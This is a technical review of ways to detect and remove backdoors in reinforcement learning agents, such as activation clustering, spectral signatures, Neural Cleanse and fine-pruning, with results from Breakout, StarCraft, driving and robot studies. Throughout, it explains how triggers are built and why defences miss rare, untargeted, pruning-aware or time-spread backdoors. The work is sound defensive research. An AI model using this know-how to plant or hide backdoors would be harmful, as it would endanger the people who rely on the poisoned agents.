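Because agents explore, the recorded action may not be the one the policy preferred. Suppose an agent with four actions acts at random in 10% of steps and prefers to go left in 10% of states. It goes left deliberately in 9% of steps and at random in another 2.5%, mostly in states where it preferred another action. Those states make up about a fifth of the "left" group, and a size test could easily mistake them for poison. However, this problem looks minor because the defender can group the states by the action that the trained policy rates highest.

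The states in which an agent takes the same action also vary a great deal. In Breakout, moving left may be the best action because the ball is falling on the left, or because it is about to bounce back from the right-hand wall. The merged digits show that variety alone need not defeat clustering, but there the network could discard the differences within a label. A policy often has to preserve them, because it may need to assign "left" a probability of 95% in one state and 40% in another. Its last layer must then represent the two states differently, even though left is the best action in both.

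The training data must also be kept, and actor-critic methods such as A3C discard each batch of play after learning from it. Storing 80 million Atari frames at 84 by 84 pixels, with one byte per pixel, would take about 560 gigabytes without compression. This is inconvenient, but a client who plans ahead can do it. DQN keeps a replay memory of a million frames. If an attacker spread 20,000 poisoned states evenly over 80 million frames, that memory would hold about 250 of them at the end of training.

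The network also changes during training, so if the defender saved activations along the way, the clusters might separate early play from late play. Activation clustering avoids this problem by running all the saved states through the finished network. But the finished agent rarely visits the states from early in training, so they may still form an unusual group of their own.

Even if the defender finds the poisoned data, removing the backdoor is harder than it is for a classifier. In the preprint of *TrojDRL*, Kiourti and colleagues object that the retraining step of spectral signatures has no clear counterpart in reinforcement learning. An agent that retrains in the environment may encounter new poisoned states, and supervised retraining would need correct actions as labels. The objection is fair for an agent that must learn by interacting with its environment. It is weaker now that algorithms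 exist for learning from recorded interactions, since a defender could delete the suspect records and train on the rest.

### The test on Breakout

Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering on their Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor. The published version of *TrojDRL* reports that k-means formed no separate cluster for the poisoned states. They attribute this to the poisoning rate of 0.025% and do not mention unstable training. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the extent of the failure is unknown. They rejected spectral signatures by argument and report no test of them.

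At a poisoning rate of 0.025%, a random sample of 100,000 training states contains 25 poisoned ones on average. Breakout has four actions, so if the agent used them equally often, each action's group would hold 25,000 states. If all 25 poisoned states fell under the attacker's chosen action, they would make up 0.1% of that group, a hundredth of the lowest rate at which Chen and colleagues tested clustering.

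K-means has little reason to give so few points a cluster of their own. Splitting *n* points into groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ reduces the total squared distance to the centres by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n}\,d^2$$

where *d* is the distance between the two groups' averages. Separating 25 poisoned states from 24,975 clean ones saves about 25*d*². Cutting the clean states in half along some natural difference saves 6,250*d*². The poisoned states would therefore have to lie about 16 times as far from the clean ones as the two clean halves lie from each other. With 10% poison, a factor of about 1.7 would be enough. The guarantee for spectral signatures weakens in a similar way: at 0.1% poison, the required gap grows from 7.7σ to about 77σ.

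Rarity could explain the failure, but the *TrojDRL* preprint also reports clustering a sample in which 10% of the images contained the trigger, and k-means still grouped the poisoned images with some of the clean ones. With three clusters, the poisoned images did get their own. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that the agent chose the target action on clean screens for two different reasons, and that the two-cluster split reflected this difference. A defender who did not already know which states were poisoned could not have known that three was the right number of clusters, or which one to distrust.

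This result is experimental evidence for the problem of varied states. It comes from one agent in one game, but the trained network did not change while the researchers clustered its activations. Neither rare poison nor drifting data can explain the result at 10% poisoning.

Clustering also failed on a backdoor whose trigger is spread over time. In *BLAST* (2025), the attacker plants a backdoor in one agent on a team playing the battle game StarCraft. The trigger is a short series of moves by an enemy unit at particular positions relative to the agent. On the map used for the defence test, the team won 96% of its games normally and 3% after the trigger. The researchers ran the finished policy to collect 28,000 clean and 950 poisoned samples, which they sorted into six groups by action. K-means did not separate the poisoned samples, and their spectral scores had much the same distribution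 as those of the clean samples.

Poison made up about 3.3% of those samples, over a hundred times the rate in the Breakout agent's training data. A likely explanation is that no single observation contains the trigger. The policy's built-in memory carries information from one step to the next, so the evidence may be spread thinly over many activations. But *BLAST* doesn't test this explanation or report detection rates. The poison's rarity may also have contributed, since its share was a little below the 5% at which spectral signatures had worked on photographs.

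### BAFFLE: the same defences on a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without letting it act in the environment. Offline learning is a useful comparison because the data cannot shift as the policy improves. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the records in each of four such datasets, three from simulated robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D) and one from a driving simulator (Carla-Lane). They trained an agent on each dataset with each of nine algorithms, for 36 agents in total.

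Each altered record paired the trigger with a harmful action and a high reward. For the robots, the trigger set three velocity readings to their median values, so each reading was ordinary on its own. For the car, the trigger was a small white patch in the corner of the camera image. The backdoor was untargeted, since the harmful action depended on the state. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, average returns fell by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. Without the trigger, the poisoning reduced the agents' performance by 3.4% on average.

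Gong and colleagues then fed the agents a mixture of clean and triggered observations. For activation clustering, they reduced the activations to three dimensions, split them into two clusters and flagged any cluster holding less than 35% of the total. For spectral signatures, they let the method remove 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, though a real defender would not know that number. Precision is the share of flagged observations that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned observations that were flagged. F1 combines the two, and a perfect detector scores 1.

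| Task | Clustering, precision | Clustering, recall | Clustering, F1 | Spectral, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Walker2D | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Carla-Lane | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 | about 0.26 |

The last figure follows from the average of 0.34 that Gong and colleagues give for the two methods together. If the mixture contained 10% poison, as the datasets did, flagging observations at random would give a precision of 10%. Clustering did no better than that on Hopper and worse on Half-Cheetah.

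Some individual results were far better than the averages. On Carla-Lane, clustering scored 1.0, 0.94 and 0.92 for agents trained with three of the algorithms, and zero for three others. The dataset and trigger were the same, so success depended heavily on how the agent had learned. The evidence is mixed on whether well-trained agents have cleaner internal features. The three agents that drove best all scored 0.68 or higher, but one of the best Walker2D agents scored zero. Some of the 36 cases are also poor tests. One Half-Cheetah agent, for example, had never learned to run. Its return was −300 even without the trigger, compared with 4,706 for the best clean agent.

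Gong and colleagues suggest that the white patch is easier to detect because it differs sharply from the pixels around it, which fits the gap between the car and the robots. The poor results may also be due to the continuous actions in these tasks. A Hopper action is three numbers, so there is no label to group by, and they describe no grouping step. Splitting all of a hopping robot's states into two groups might just separate the moments in the air from those on the ground.

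In this comparison, the failures cannot be explained by training data that shifted with the policy, because the dataset was fixed, or by the poison being rare, because the poison rate was 10%. Most offline algorithms still learn from their own changing value estimates, so other kinds of instability could still be a cause. But one of the nine, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning. It learns to copy the recorded actions, so its data and targets are both fixed. Clustering still scored only 0.06 on the Hopper agent trained this way and 0.08 on the Half-Cheetah agent.

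The other defences in *BAFFLE* did little better:

- **Neural Cleanse** identified one of the nine poisoned agents on Walker2D, one on Carla-Lane and none on the other two tasks.
- **Fine-tuning** used the clean records that the attacker had replaced, which the agents had never seen. It lasted a tenth as long as the original training. With the trigger appearing every 20 steps, average returns changed by +3.4%, +8.1%, −0.9% and +1.2% on the four tasks.
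- **Filtering observations**, with a defence designed for reinforcement learning, raised the triggered return in 25 of 32 cases, but usually only slightly. One of the larger gains took a Hopper agent from 911 to 1,502, when it normally earned 3,544.
- **Random noise** in the observations barely interfered with the trigger. The average loss of performance went from 31.0% to 30.4%.

The fine-tuning result makes sense because clean records never contain the trigger, so training on them does not push the agent to change its response to it. However, the experiment tested only one fine-tuning recipe and one length of training. As a control, Gong and colleagues also tested the trigger on clean agents. It lowered their returns by only 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for poisoned agents in the same setting, so most of the damage came from the backdoor rather than from the altered readings themselves.

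They also recommend that publishers post a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Users could then detect tampering by a third party without searching the data for poison, but the hash would not help if the original publisher was the attacker.

### When there is no poisoned data to search

These methods assume that the defender has the poisoned data, but an attacker can also add a backdoor after an agent has been trained. In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), the attacker takes a driving controller that has learned to smooth out traffic jams, retrains it on a mixture of genuine and trigger examples, and hands over only the resulting network. The trigger is a plausible combination of speeds and distances between cars. In all 20 simulated runs, it made the controlled car crash into the one ahead. Even a complete log of the original training would contain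 no poisoned data, because the attacker added the backdoor later and never shared the retraining examples.

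## Reconstructing the trigger from outputs: Neural Cleanse

A defender who has only the finished network cannot search for poisoned examples, but can measure the smallest input change that forces each output. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to defend classifiers. The method needs the network's weights and some clean inputs, but no training data. In the preprint of *TrojDRL*, Kiourti and colleagues called it the most promising existing defence for agents, and it was the only one that found a trigger in their tests.

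### The smallest patch that forces each label

Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that makes a network assign each label to every input, then checks whether one of these patches is abnormally small. For example, an attacker would have to paint over much of each picture to make a normal network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, but a small yellow square is enough if the network has been backdoored to respond to it. The smallest patch that forces the attacker's label can therefore be no larger than the trigger, while the other labels should need much larger patches.

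It describes a patch with a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, and colour channel *c*, the patched image is

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, 1 replaces it, and values in between blend the two. Real triggers mostly use only 0 and 1, but the values in between let the defender adjust the mask gradually by gradient descent. For each label *y<sub>t</sub>*, the defender solves

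$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\ell(y_t,f(x'))\big]+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here *f* is the network, *X* is the set of clean inputs, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives label *y<sub>t</sub>* a low probability. The size of the mask, |*m*|, is the sum of its values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of pixels it replaces. The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too high, the patch is tiny but doesn't work, and if it is too low, the patch works but may cover half the picture. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of clean images to the chosen label.

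A patch found in this way is a restored trigger. In four classifiers with ordinary patch backdoors, it appeared in the same place as the original and was somewhat smaller, because the penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to set off the backdoor. For a 16-pixel square on handwritten digits, the restored trigger had a mask size of 12. In two face-recognition networks, where the attacker had tied the trigger to particular neurons, the restored triggers still set off the backdoor but looked different from the originals and appeared elsewhere in the image. One had a mask size of 311, against 3,481 for the original.

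### Spotting the odd mask

To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The defender takes the median of all the mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of label *k* is

$$\frac{\big|\,|m_k|-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. All six of their backdoored classifiers had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in a network that recognised 1,283 faces and one in a network that recognised 2,622.

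Breakout has only four actions, so the same calculation for a Breakout agent uses four numbers. The mask sizes below are invented:

| Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 60, 64, 70 | 62 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 58, 60, 64, 70 | 62 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 58, 63, 64, 65 | 63.5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 9, 40, 64, 90 | 52 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 9, 10, 64, 70 | 37 | 27.5 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the distances from the median are 53, 2, 2 and 8. Their median is 5, so the first action's index is 53 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 7, and the defender flags it. In the second row, no index reaches 2. The highest, 1.8, belongs to the largest mask, which the method would ignore anyway.

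The other rows show how fragile the index is. In the third row, it flags a mask of 58 because the other three masks happen to be almost equal. In the fourth, it misses a mask of 9 because the others vary a lot. In the last, two actions have small masks and it flags neither.

With four sizes *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c* ≤ *d*, the rule reduces to a single comparison. It flags the smallest mask when

$$\frac{b+c}{2}-a>1.4826\,(d-b)$$

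To be flagged, the smallest mask must therefore be further from the median than about one and a half times the range of the other three. If the median is 62 and the sizes of the other three masks span more than 42, even a mask of size zero would not be flagged.

False alarms are also a problem. If a clean agent's four mask sizes were drawn uniformly at random from some range, the rule would flag about one clean agent in five. With hundreds of labels, it would flag almost none, because the index of even the smallest mask settles near 1.35. For an agent with only two actions, both masks always have an index of 0.67, so the rule can never flag anything. Wang and colleagues tested classifiers with between 10 and 2,622 labels, which gave them more mask sizes from which to calculate the statistic.

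Neural Cleanse also assumes that most labels are clean. When several labels each had their own trigger, the outlier test worked only if at most 3 of 10 digit labels or 8 of 43 traffic sign labels were affected. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct the trigger for every affected label, so a person looking at the reconstructed patches might have spotted the triggers.

Neural Cleanse also struggles to detect large triggers. On traffic signs, it could no longer detect a square covering more than about 19% of the image. The limit was 39% for the network with 1,283 faces and 18% for the one with ten digits. Wang and colleagues explain that having more labels tends to make larger triggers detectable. Agents with a handful of actions are therefore at the low end of this range, although the three-by-three trigger in Breakout covers only about 0.1% of the screen.

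### One right trigger and four wrong ones

Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their backdoored Breakout agents. For the agent with a targeted backdoor, it reconstructed a patch close to the real trigger, a grey square in the top left corner. The published version of *TrojDRL* concludes that a defender could claim to have detected the trigger "by visual inspection". The paper gives no mask sizes or anomaly indices, so readers can't tell whether the automatic rule would have flagged the action. But a compact patch in an empty corner of the screen would look suspicious even to someone who had never seen the real trigger.

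This was a partial success. The poisoned states were extremely rare in the training data, but this does not affect a method that examines what the network has learned. The agent had also gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the data and learning targets keep changing. This is only one agent in one game, but it shows that unstable training does not by itself prevent a defender from reconstructing a trigger.

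For the agent with an untargeted backdoor, Neural Cleanse produced four different patches, one per action, and none of them was the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that the backdoor is targeted. The attacker had rewarded random actions whenever the trigger square was present, so the agent learned to choose almost at random when it appeared. If each action then has a probability of about 25%, the cross-entropy loss for any one of them is about 1.39. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch with a loss close to zero, so it passes over the real trigger for all four actions and returns a different patch.

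In the classifiers with several infected labels, each trigger forced one label and only the outlier test failed. In the untargeted agent, the reconstruction itself failed because the backdoor had no single target action. A classifier trained to give random wrong answers would pose the same difficulty.

A defender could instead search for the patch that changes the action probabilities most, in any direction. But networks without backdoors are also sensitive to some small patches, so the defender would need another way to tell these patches from a trigger. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the reward the agent loses, and reports that this detects backdoors better than methods designed for classifiers do.

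### Why actions make poor labels

Neural Cleanse treats each action as a label. Agents differ from classifiers in several ways that make this awkward, but unstable training explains little of the difficulty because the policy is fixed during the search.

**One action may dominate.** Suppose a car's policy goes straight in 95% of the sampled motorway states. A patch for "straight" then has to change only another 4% of the decisions to reach the 99% target, so it may be tiny, and a policy with no backdoor could be flagged. Wang and colleagues describe searching over inputs from the other labels, which here are the 5% of states where the car prefers to turn. That helps, but if many of those states are close calls, a small patch could still change the decisions. The problem comes from the task, so even a policy trained without any instability would have it.

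In some states, several actions may be equally good. A stop sign differs from a speed-limit sign in many ways, and a classifier learns to rely on those differences. When the ball in Breakout is far away, however, the policy may score left only slightly higher than right, and a small patch could reverse the choice. The same patch must also work when the ball is about to reach the paddle, so its size depends on how many such moments the defender's sample contains.

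An agent's preferred actions keep changing between updates even after its scores level off, so two saved versions of the same clean agent might produce different mask sizes. With four actions, a small difference in mask size can decide whether the rule raises an alarm.

The lack of a correct action also complicates the repair. Once Wang and colleagues have reconstructed a trigger, they stamp it onto a fifth of a small set of clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network for one pass over the whole set. In all six classifiers, this reduced the attack success rate from at least 97% to below 7%. For an agent, the obvious substitute for the correct label is the action that the suspect policy chooses on the same screen without the trigger, since the backdoor should be inactive there.

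**Continuous actions can't be searched one by one.** Neural Cleanse runs its search once per label, but a robot's action may be any combination of forces at its joints. A defender could divide each force into ten levels, which makes 1,000 actions for a robot with three joints and a million for one with six. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label on their face-recognition network. At that speed, the search would take about four hours for the first robot and more than five months for the second.

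Neural Cleanse also describes a shortcut that stops each search early and finishes only the most promising ones, which reduced the time for 1,283 faces from 5.2 hours to 1.3. But the form of the agent's output would still cause a problem, because a patch that produces one combination of force levels comes close to producing similar combinations. Many neighbouring actions might then have small masks, and the outlier test assumes that few do. The defender could search for the patch and the target action together, which avoids listing every action but leaves no set of masks to compare.

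**The trigger may be a sequence.** The objective looks for one patch that works on one input. If the agent takes the last four frames as input, the search could still find a trigger that fits within those frames, but it cannot find a longer sequence. In contests between agents, *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes the triggered state as resulting from both agents' states and actions. The defender cannot reproduce that state by pasting pixels into an observation, and has to make the opponent move and let the environment respond.

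Reinforcement learning makes such triggers possible, but Neural Cleanse is also unreliable against unusual triggers in classifiers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in the image, so they fail when it is a change in the image's style.

**The agent has to produce the inputs.** Wang and colleagues detected backdoors in classifiers equally well with half of the test images. A defender testing an agent usually has to let it play and record what it sees. The finished policy visits a stable mix of states, so drift is a problem only if the agent continues to learn. It is harder to record a wide enough range of situations, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a competent agent rarely gets into trouble. A reconstructed patch that works on 99% of the recorded frames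 may not work in the situations that matter.

This problem is more serious with a partial backdoor, which works only on some inputs. Wang and colleagues had already found a partial backdoor in a digit classifier by searching every pair of original and target labels, so Kiourti and colleagues slightly overstated the case when they wrote in their preprint that nobody had demonstrated a defence. But Kiourti and colleagues also described a harder version, in which the trigger works on only some of the inputs within a label. In Breakout, the trigger might work only when the ball is falling on the left, although the agent also moves left in many other situations. A search that averages over all these situations could easily miss the trigger.

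The recorded states also have to be clean. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *SHINE* that this is much harder to arrange for agents than for classifiers. To test a self-driving car, for example, the defender needs a simulator of roads and traffic, which probably has to come from a specialist company. An attacker may be able to get the same simulator. Agents face this obstacle because they have to interact with an environment, whether or not their training was stable.

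### Later tests on agents

Neural Cleanse has mostly performed worse in tests since *TrojDRL*. In *BAFFLE*, it identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents. Those agents had continuous actions and untargeted backdoors, both of which the method is known to handle poorly. Yuan and colleagues report that their method outperformed Neural Cleanse. They attribute the poor performance of classifier defences to the fact that agents make sequential decisions and have different outputs from classifiers.

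In the most recent comparison (2026), Chen and colleagues, who developed *Plan2Cleanse*, used Neural Cleanse to repair Pong and Breakout agents backdoored with a three-by-three-pixel trigger. They ended each game of Pong at the first point, so a score of 1 means the agent won every time and a score near 0 means it won about half the time.

| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, triggered | Breakout, clean | Breakout, triggered |
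|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1.00 | 0.03 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| After Neural Cleanse | 0.87 | −0.04 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

In Pong, the repair failed to remove the backdoor, since the agent still lost about half its games when the trigger appeared. The Breakout result is harder to interpret because the repaired agent lost almost two thirds of its score even without the trigger, so the retraining itself did a lot of damage. Chen and colleagues don't report whether Neural Cleanse restored the right patch, so a correct patch followed by bad retraining could also explain these scores. The backdoors could be countered, since agents protected by any of three defences designed for them scored at least 0.95 in Pong and 19.9 in Breakout with the trigger present.

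*PolicyCleanse* (2022) applies reconstruction to triggers made of an opponent's moves, searching for actions instead of pixels. Within 2,000 training iterations, it found a trigger at least 11.6% of the time for simulated four-legged "ants" and at least 36.6% of the time for simulated humanoids. It found none in clean agents. The reconstructed moves harmed the backdoored agents about as much as the real trigger did.

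When Chen and colleagues tested *PolicyCleanse* again with up to 1,000 episodes per search, it succeeded in about 60% of searches on both humanoids and ants. On the humanoids, random moves found a trigger only 3% of the time, so the guided search clearly helped. On the ants, random moves did just as well as *PolicyCleanse*, perhaps because an ant has a limited range of movement and random moves can produce a trigger by chance.

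Chen and colleagues also reuse the anomaly index for the ants, applying it to returns instead of mask sizes. They play a candidate sequence of moves against the agent, compare the agent's losses with those from 500 random sequences, and accept the candidate as a trigger if the index is above 4. This method needs neither a list of actions nor a fixed patch, and 500 values give a much steadier median and MAD than four masks.

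## Removing the backdoor: pruning, fine-tuning and resetting neurons

Neural Cleanse repairs a network by training it to ignore a trigger that the defender has reconstructed. Pruning and fine-tuning skip the reconstruction. The defender cuts neurons, trains the network further on clean data, or does both, hoping to remove the backdoor. This requires the network's weights and some clean inputs, but the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether the network has a backdoor.

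### Cutting the neurons that clean inputs leave idle

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on an observation from *BadNets*: pictures with the trigger excite some neurons that stay almost silent on ordinary pictures. (This is a different Liu from the one who scored neurons by their gradients.) If those neurons carry the backdoor, removing them should disable it without hurting the network's normal work. The method has four steps:

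1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, test the network's accuracy on clean inputs, and repeat.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data, using a small learning rate.

Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so accuracy and the attack success rate stay the same. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, and the attack success rate collapses while accuracy holds. After that, it removes neurons that the network needs, and accuracy falls. Because the defender can measure accuracy but not attack success, they have to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

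Liu and colleagues tested this on three classifiers. In the first, a certain pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify anyone as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. In the third, a Post-it note made the traffic-sign network make random mistakes. They had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the backdoors stopped working. With the 4% stopping rule, pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

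An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that the ordinary task uses and leave the idle neurons in place as decoys. With such a "pruning-aware" backdoor in the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. Fine-tuning deals with this case because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training can change them. The table gives attack success rates after each defence.

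| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it took minutes, whereas training from scratch can take days. However, it left much of the untargeted backdoor in the traffic-sign network. Liu and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are harder to suppress on this measure because any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success for the attacker.

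All three classifiers were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input. Results on other networks have been worse. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) tried pruning on a fully connected network that detects attacks in internet traffic. Pruning by average activation didn't remove the backdoor, whether it covered every layer, only the first or only the last. Most neurons served both the backdoor and the ordinary task. Adding fine-tuning helped noticeably only when pruning was confined to the first layer, and even then not reliably. These results matter for agents because many that work from sensor readings rather than images are also small fully connected networks. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) still described finding the backdoor neurons as an open challenge for classifiers.

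### Idle neurons in an agent

Pruning assumes that neurons with low activity are likely to be unnecessary or malicious. In an agent, neurons also go dormant during ordinary training. This does little direct harm to pruning, because it removes dormant neurons first and agents play just as well without them. But it means that having many dormant neurons is not evidence of a backdoor.

Dormancy may also affect where the backdoor forms. Suppose half of a layer's ReLU neurons are already dormant when an attacker plants a backdoor in a trained agent. Unless the trigger activates some of them, they receive no gradient, and the backdoor has to form among the neurons that the agent uses to play. The result would resemble a pruning-aware backdoor even if the attacker had not planned for pruning, because a defender would prune the dormant neurons first and leave the backdoor in place. This is a conjecture,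 and there is a little evidence against it. Ma and colleagues looked at the weights in one layer of a backdoored agent and found that the neurons most strongly tied to the backdoor had little to do with normal play, which is the condition pruning needs to work.

More seriously, a neuron's average activity depends on which states the agent visits, so the ranking of neurons can reverse. In the game with three rooms, a neuron that outputs 2 in the last room and 0 elsewhere averages 0.16 for the early agent, which rarely gets there, and 0.6 for the later one. If another neuron outputs 0.3 everywhere, pruning the least active neuron first would remove the last-room neuron when activity is measured on the early agent's states, but the other neuron when it is measured on the later agent's.

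A defender can avoid most of this by recording states from the finished policy, but rare situations are still a problem. A walking robot might have a neuron that fires only when it stumbles, at a strength of 5, once in every thousand steps, giving an average activation of 0.005. A backdoor neuron also responds strongly to something that almost never happens, so its average on clean play is similarly low and can't distinguish it from the neuron that keeps the robot from falling. Classifiers have rare inputs too, but their defenders can add more photographs of the rare signs, whereas the robot's defender has to get it to stumble to record the states that activate the useful neuron.

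The stopping rule is also harder to apply, because an agent's return varies from game to game, whereas a classifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is steady. In the Breakout experiments of Yu and colleagues, the agent averaged 445 points with a spread of 125. A 4% drop is about 18 points. If the spread is between single games, the defender would need roughly 400 games before a cut and 400 after it to detect that drop reliably, which makes cutting neurons one at a time slow. A pruned policy also acts a little differently and reaches different states from those used to rank the neurons, so the ranking becomes more outdated with each cut.

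Many control agents also use the tanh activation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A tanh neuron that swings between these extremes can average zero while strongly affecting the network's output, and one stuck at −1 has the lowest possible average although it contributes only a constant. Ranking neurons by absolute activation, or by how much their activation varies, would help, but this is not quite the method Liu and colleagues tested.

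Direct tests of pruning on DRL policies are hard to find, so these difficulties remain mostly theoretical. *BIRD*, by Chen and colleagues, leaves neuron pruning to future work and instead resets the neurons that respond most strongly to a reconstructed trigger. This avoids ranking neurons by clean activity, but the defender must first find a trigger. In the closest experiment to a pruning test, Ma and colleagues repeatedly reset an agent's most dormant neurons while an attacker was still planting the backdoor, and the resets had little effect on it.

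### Fine-tuning on games without the trigger

Fine-tuning has been tested more. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang and colleagues tried it on simulated bodies that compete in pairs. In Run to Goal, each player tries to reach its own finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker, and in Sumo the players try to knock each other over. The trigger was an opponent standing still for a while, usually at the start, which made the victim switch to a policy designed to lose as quickly as possible.

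The victim's network was an LSTM, which has built-in memory, so it could keep failing after the opponent had started moving again. Wang and colleagues trained it to copy actions recorded from games in which a hand-written rule switched between a winning and a losing policy.

To remove the backdoor, they recorded 1,000 normal games and trained each victim on them for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Then they ran 1,000 test games per task. The table shows how often the victim won.

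| Task | Trigger, before | Trigger, after | No trigger, before | Two normal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

After fine-tuning, the victim regained 58% of its lost wins in Run to Goal with ants and 67% in Sumo, but only 21% in You Shall Not Pass. With humanoids in Run to Goal it did worse than before, which Wang and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by at most about one percentage point. The differences in the table are too large to be explained by chance in the test games, but a second fine-tuning run might have given different results.

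Win rates also don't distinguish losses from ties. In Run to Goal with humanoids, 69% of the triggered games ended in a tie, and the victim lost only 21%, compared with 52% without the trigger. In this game, the backdoor mostly stopped the victim from winning, without making the opponent win more often.

These victim agents learned by imitation from a fixed set of recordings and were fine-tuned on recordings too. Their training data did not drift and they had no moving value targets, so the usual instability of reinforcement learning cannot explain why the backdoor survived. Fine-tuning had also failed on the traffic-sign classifier, lowering attack success only from 99% to 92%.

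### Why clean data give little pressure to forget

The gradients explain why an ordinary network can keep its backdoor through a lot of clean training. Take one ReLU neuron with input *x*, incoming weights *w*, bias *b* and output *h* = max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*). It feeds the next layer through a weight *v*, as part of a sum *z*. For a loss *L*, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x+b>0]\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,h$$

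The term in bold is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the neuron is off for every clean input, both gradients are zero for all the data, and gradient descent leaves its weights as the attacker set them, however long fine-tuning runs. A penalty on large weights could still shrink them, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise is certain to destroy the backdoor, since in the limit it is equivalent to retraining from a random network, but nobody knows how much is enough.

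When an agent learns from reward, the same thing happens at the level of whole states. The policy gradient can be written, up to a constant, as a sum over the states that the agent visits:

$$\nabla_\theta J\;\propto\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

In a clean environment the agent never visits a state with the trigger, so *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) is zero for all such states and they contribute nothing to the sum. The agent might take a disastrous action if it reached one, but this never happens during fine-tuning, so it never receives the bad reward. The agent already plays well in the states it does visit, so the remaining terms are small.

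Any forgetting is therefore a side effect of updates for ordinary states, which change weights that the backdoor also uses. How much this weakens the backdoor depends on the network, the task and the length of training, so results vary a lot between experiments. Fine-tuning in *BAFFLE* barely changed the agents' triggered returns, and two later studies that tested it on nearly the same tasks reported very different results.

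In *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored policies in clean environments, using five policies for each of nine settings. With the trigger on screen, fine-tuning raised the Breakout agents' score from 8.0 to 10.6, compared with a normal score of 298. In Qbert, the score rose from 150 to 173, compared with a normal score of 13,488. Yu and colleagues got far better results by retraining their agents with PPO, which raised the triggered Breakout score from 33 to 309.

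The next table shows what share of the lost performance further training restored in each study. A figure of 100% means the agent does as well with the trigger as it originally did without it. QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training teams of agents.

| Task | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | not tested | 1% | 67% |
| Space Invaders | not tested | 0% | 105% |
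| Team trained with QMIX | not tested | 0% | 79% |
| Team trained with COMA | not tested | 4% | 78% |
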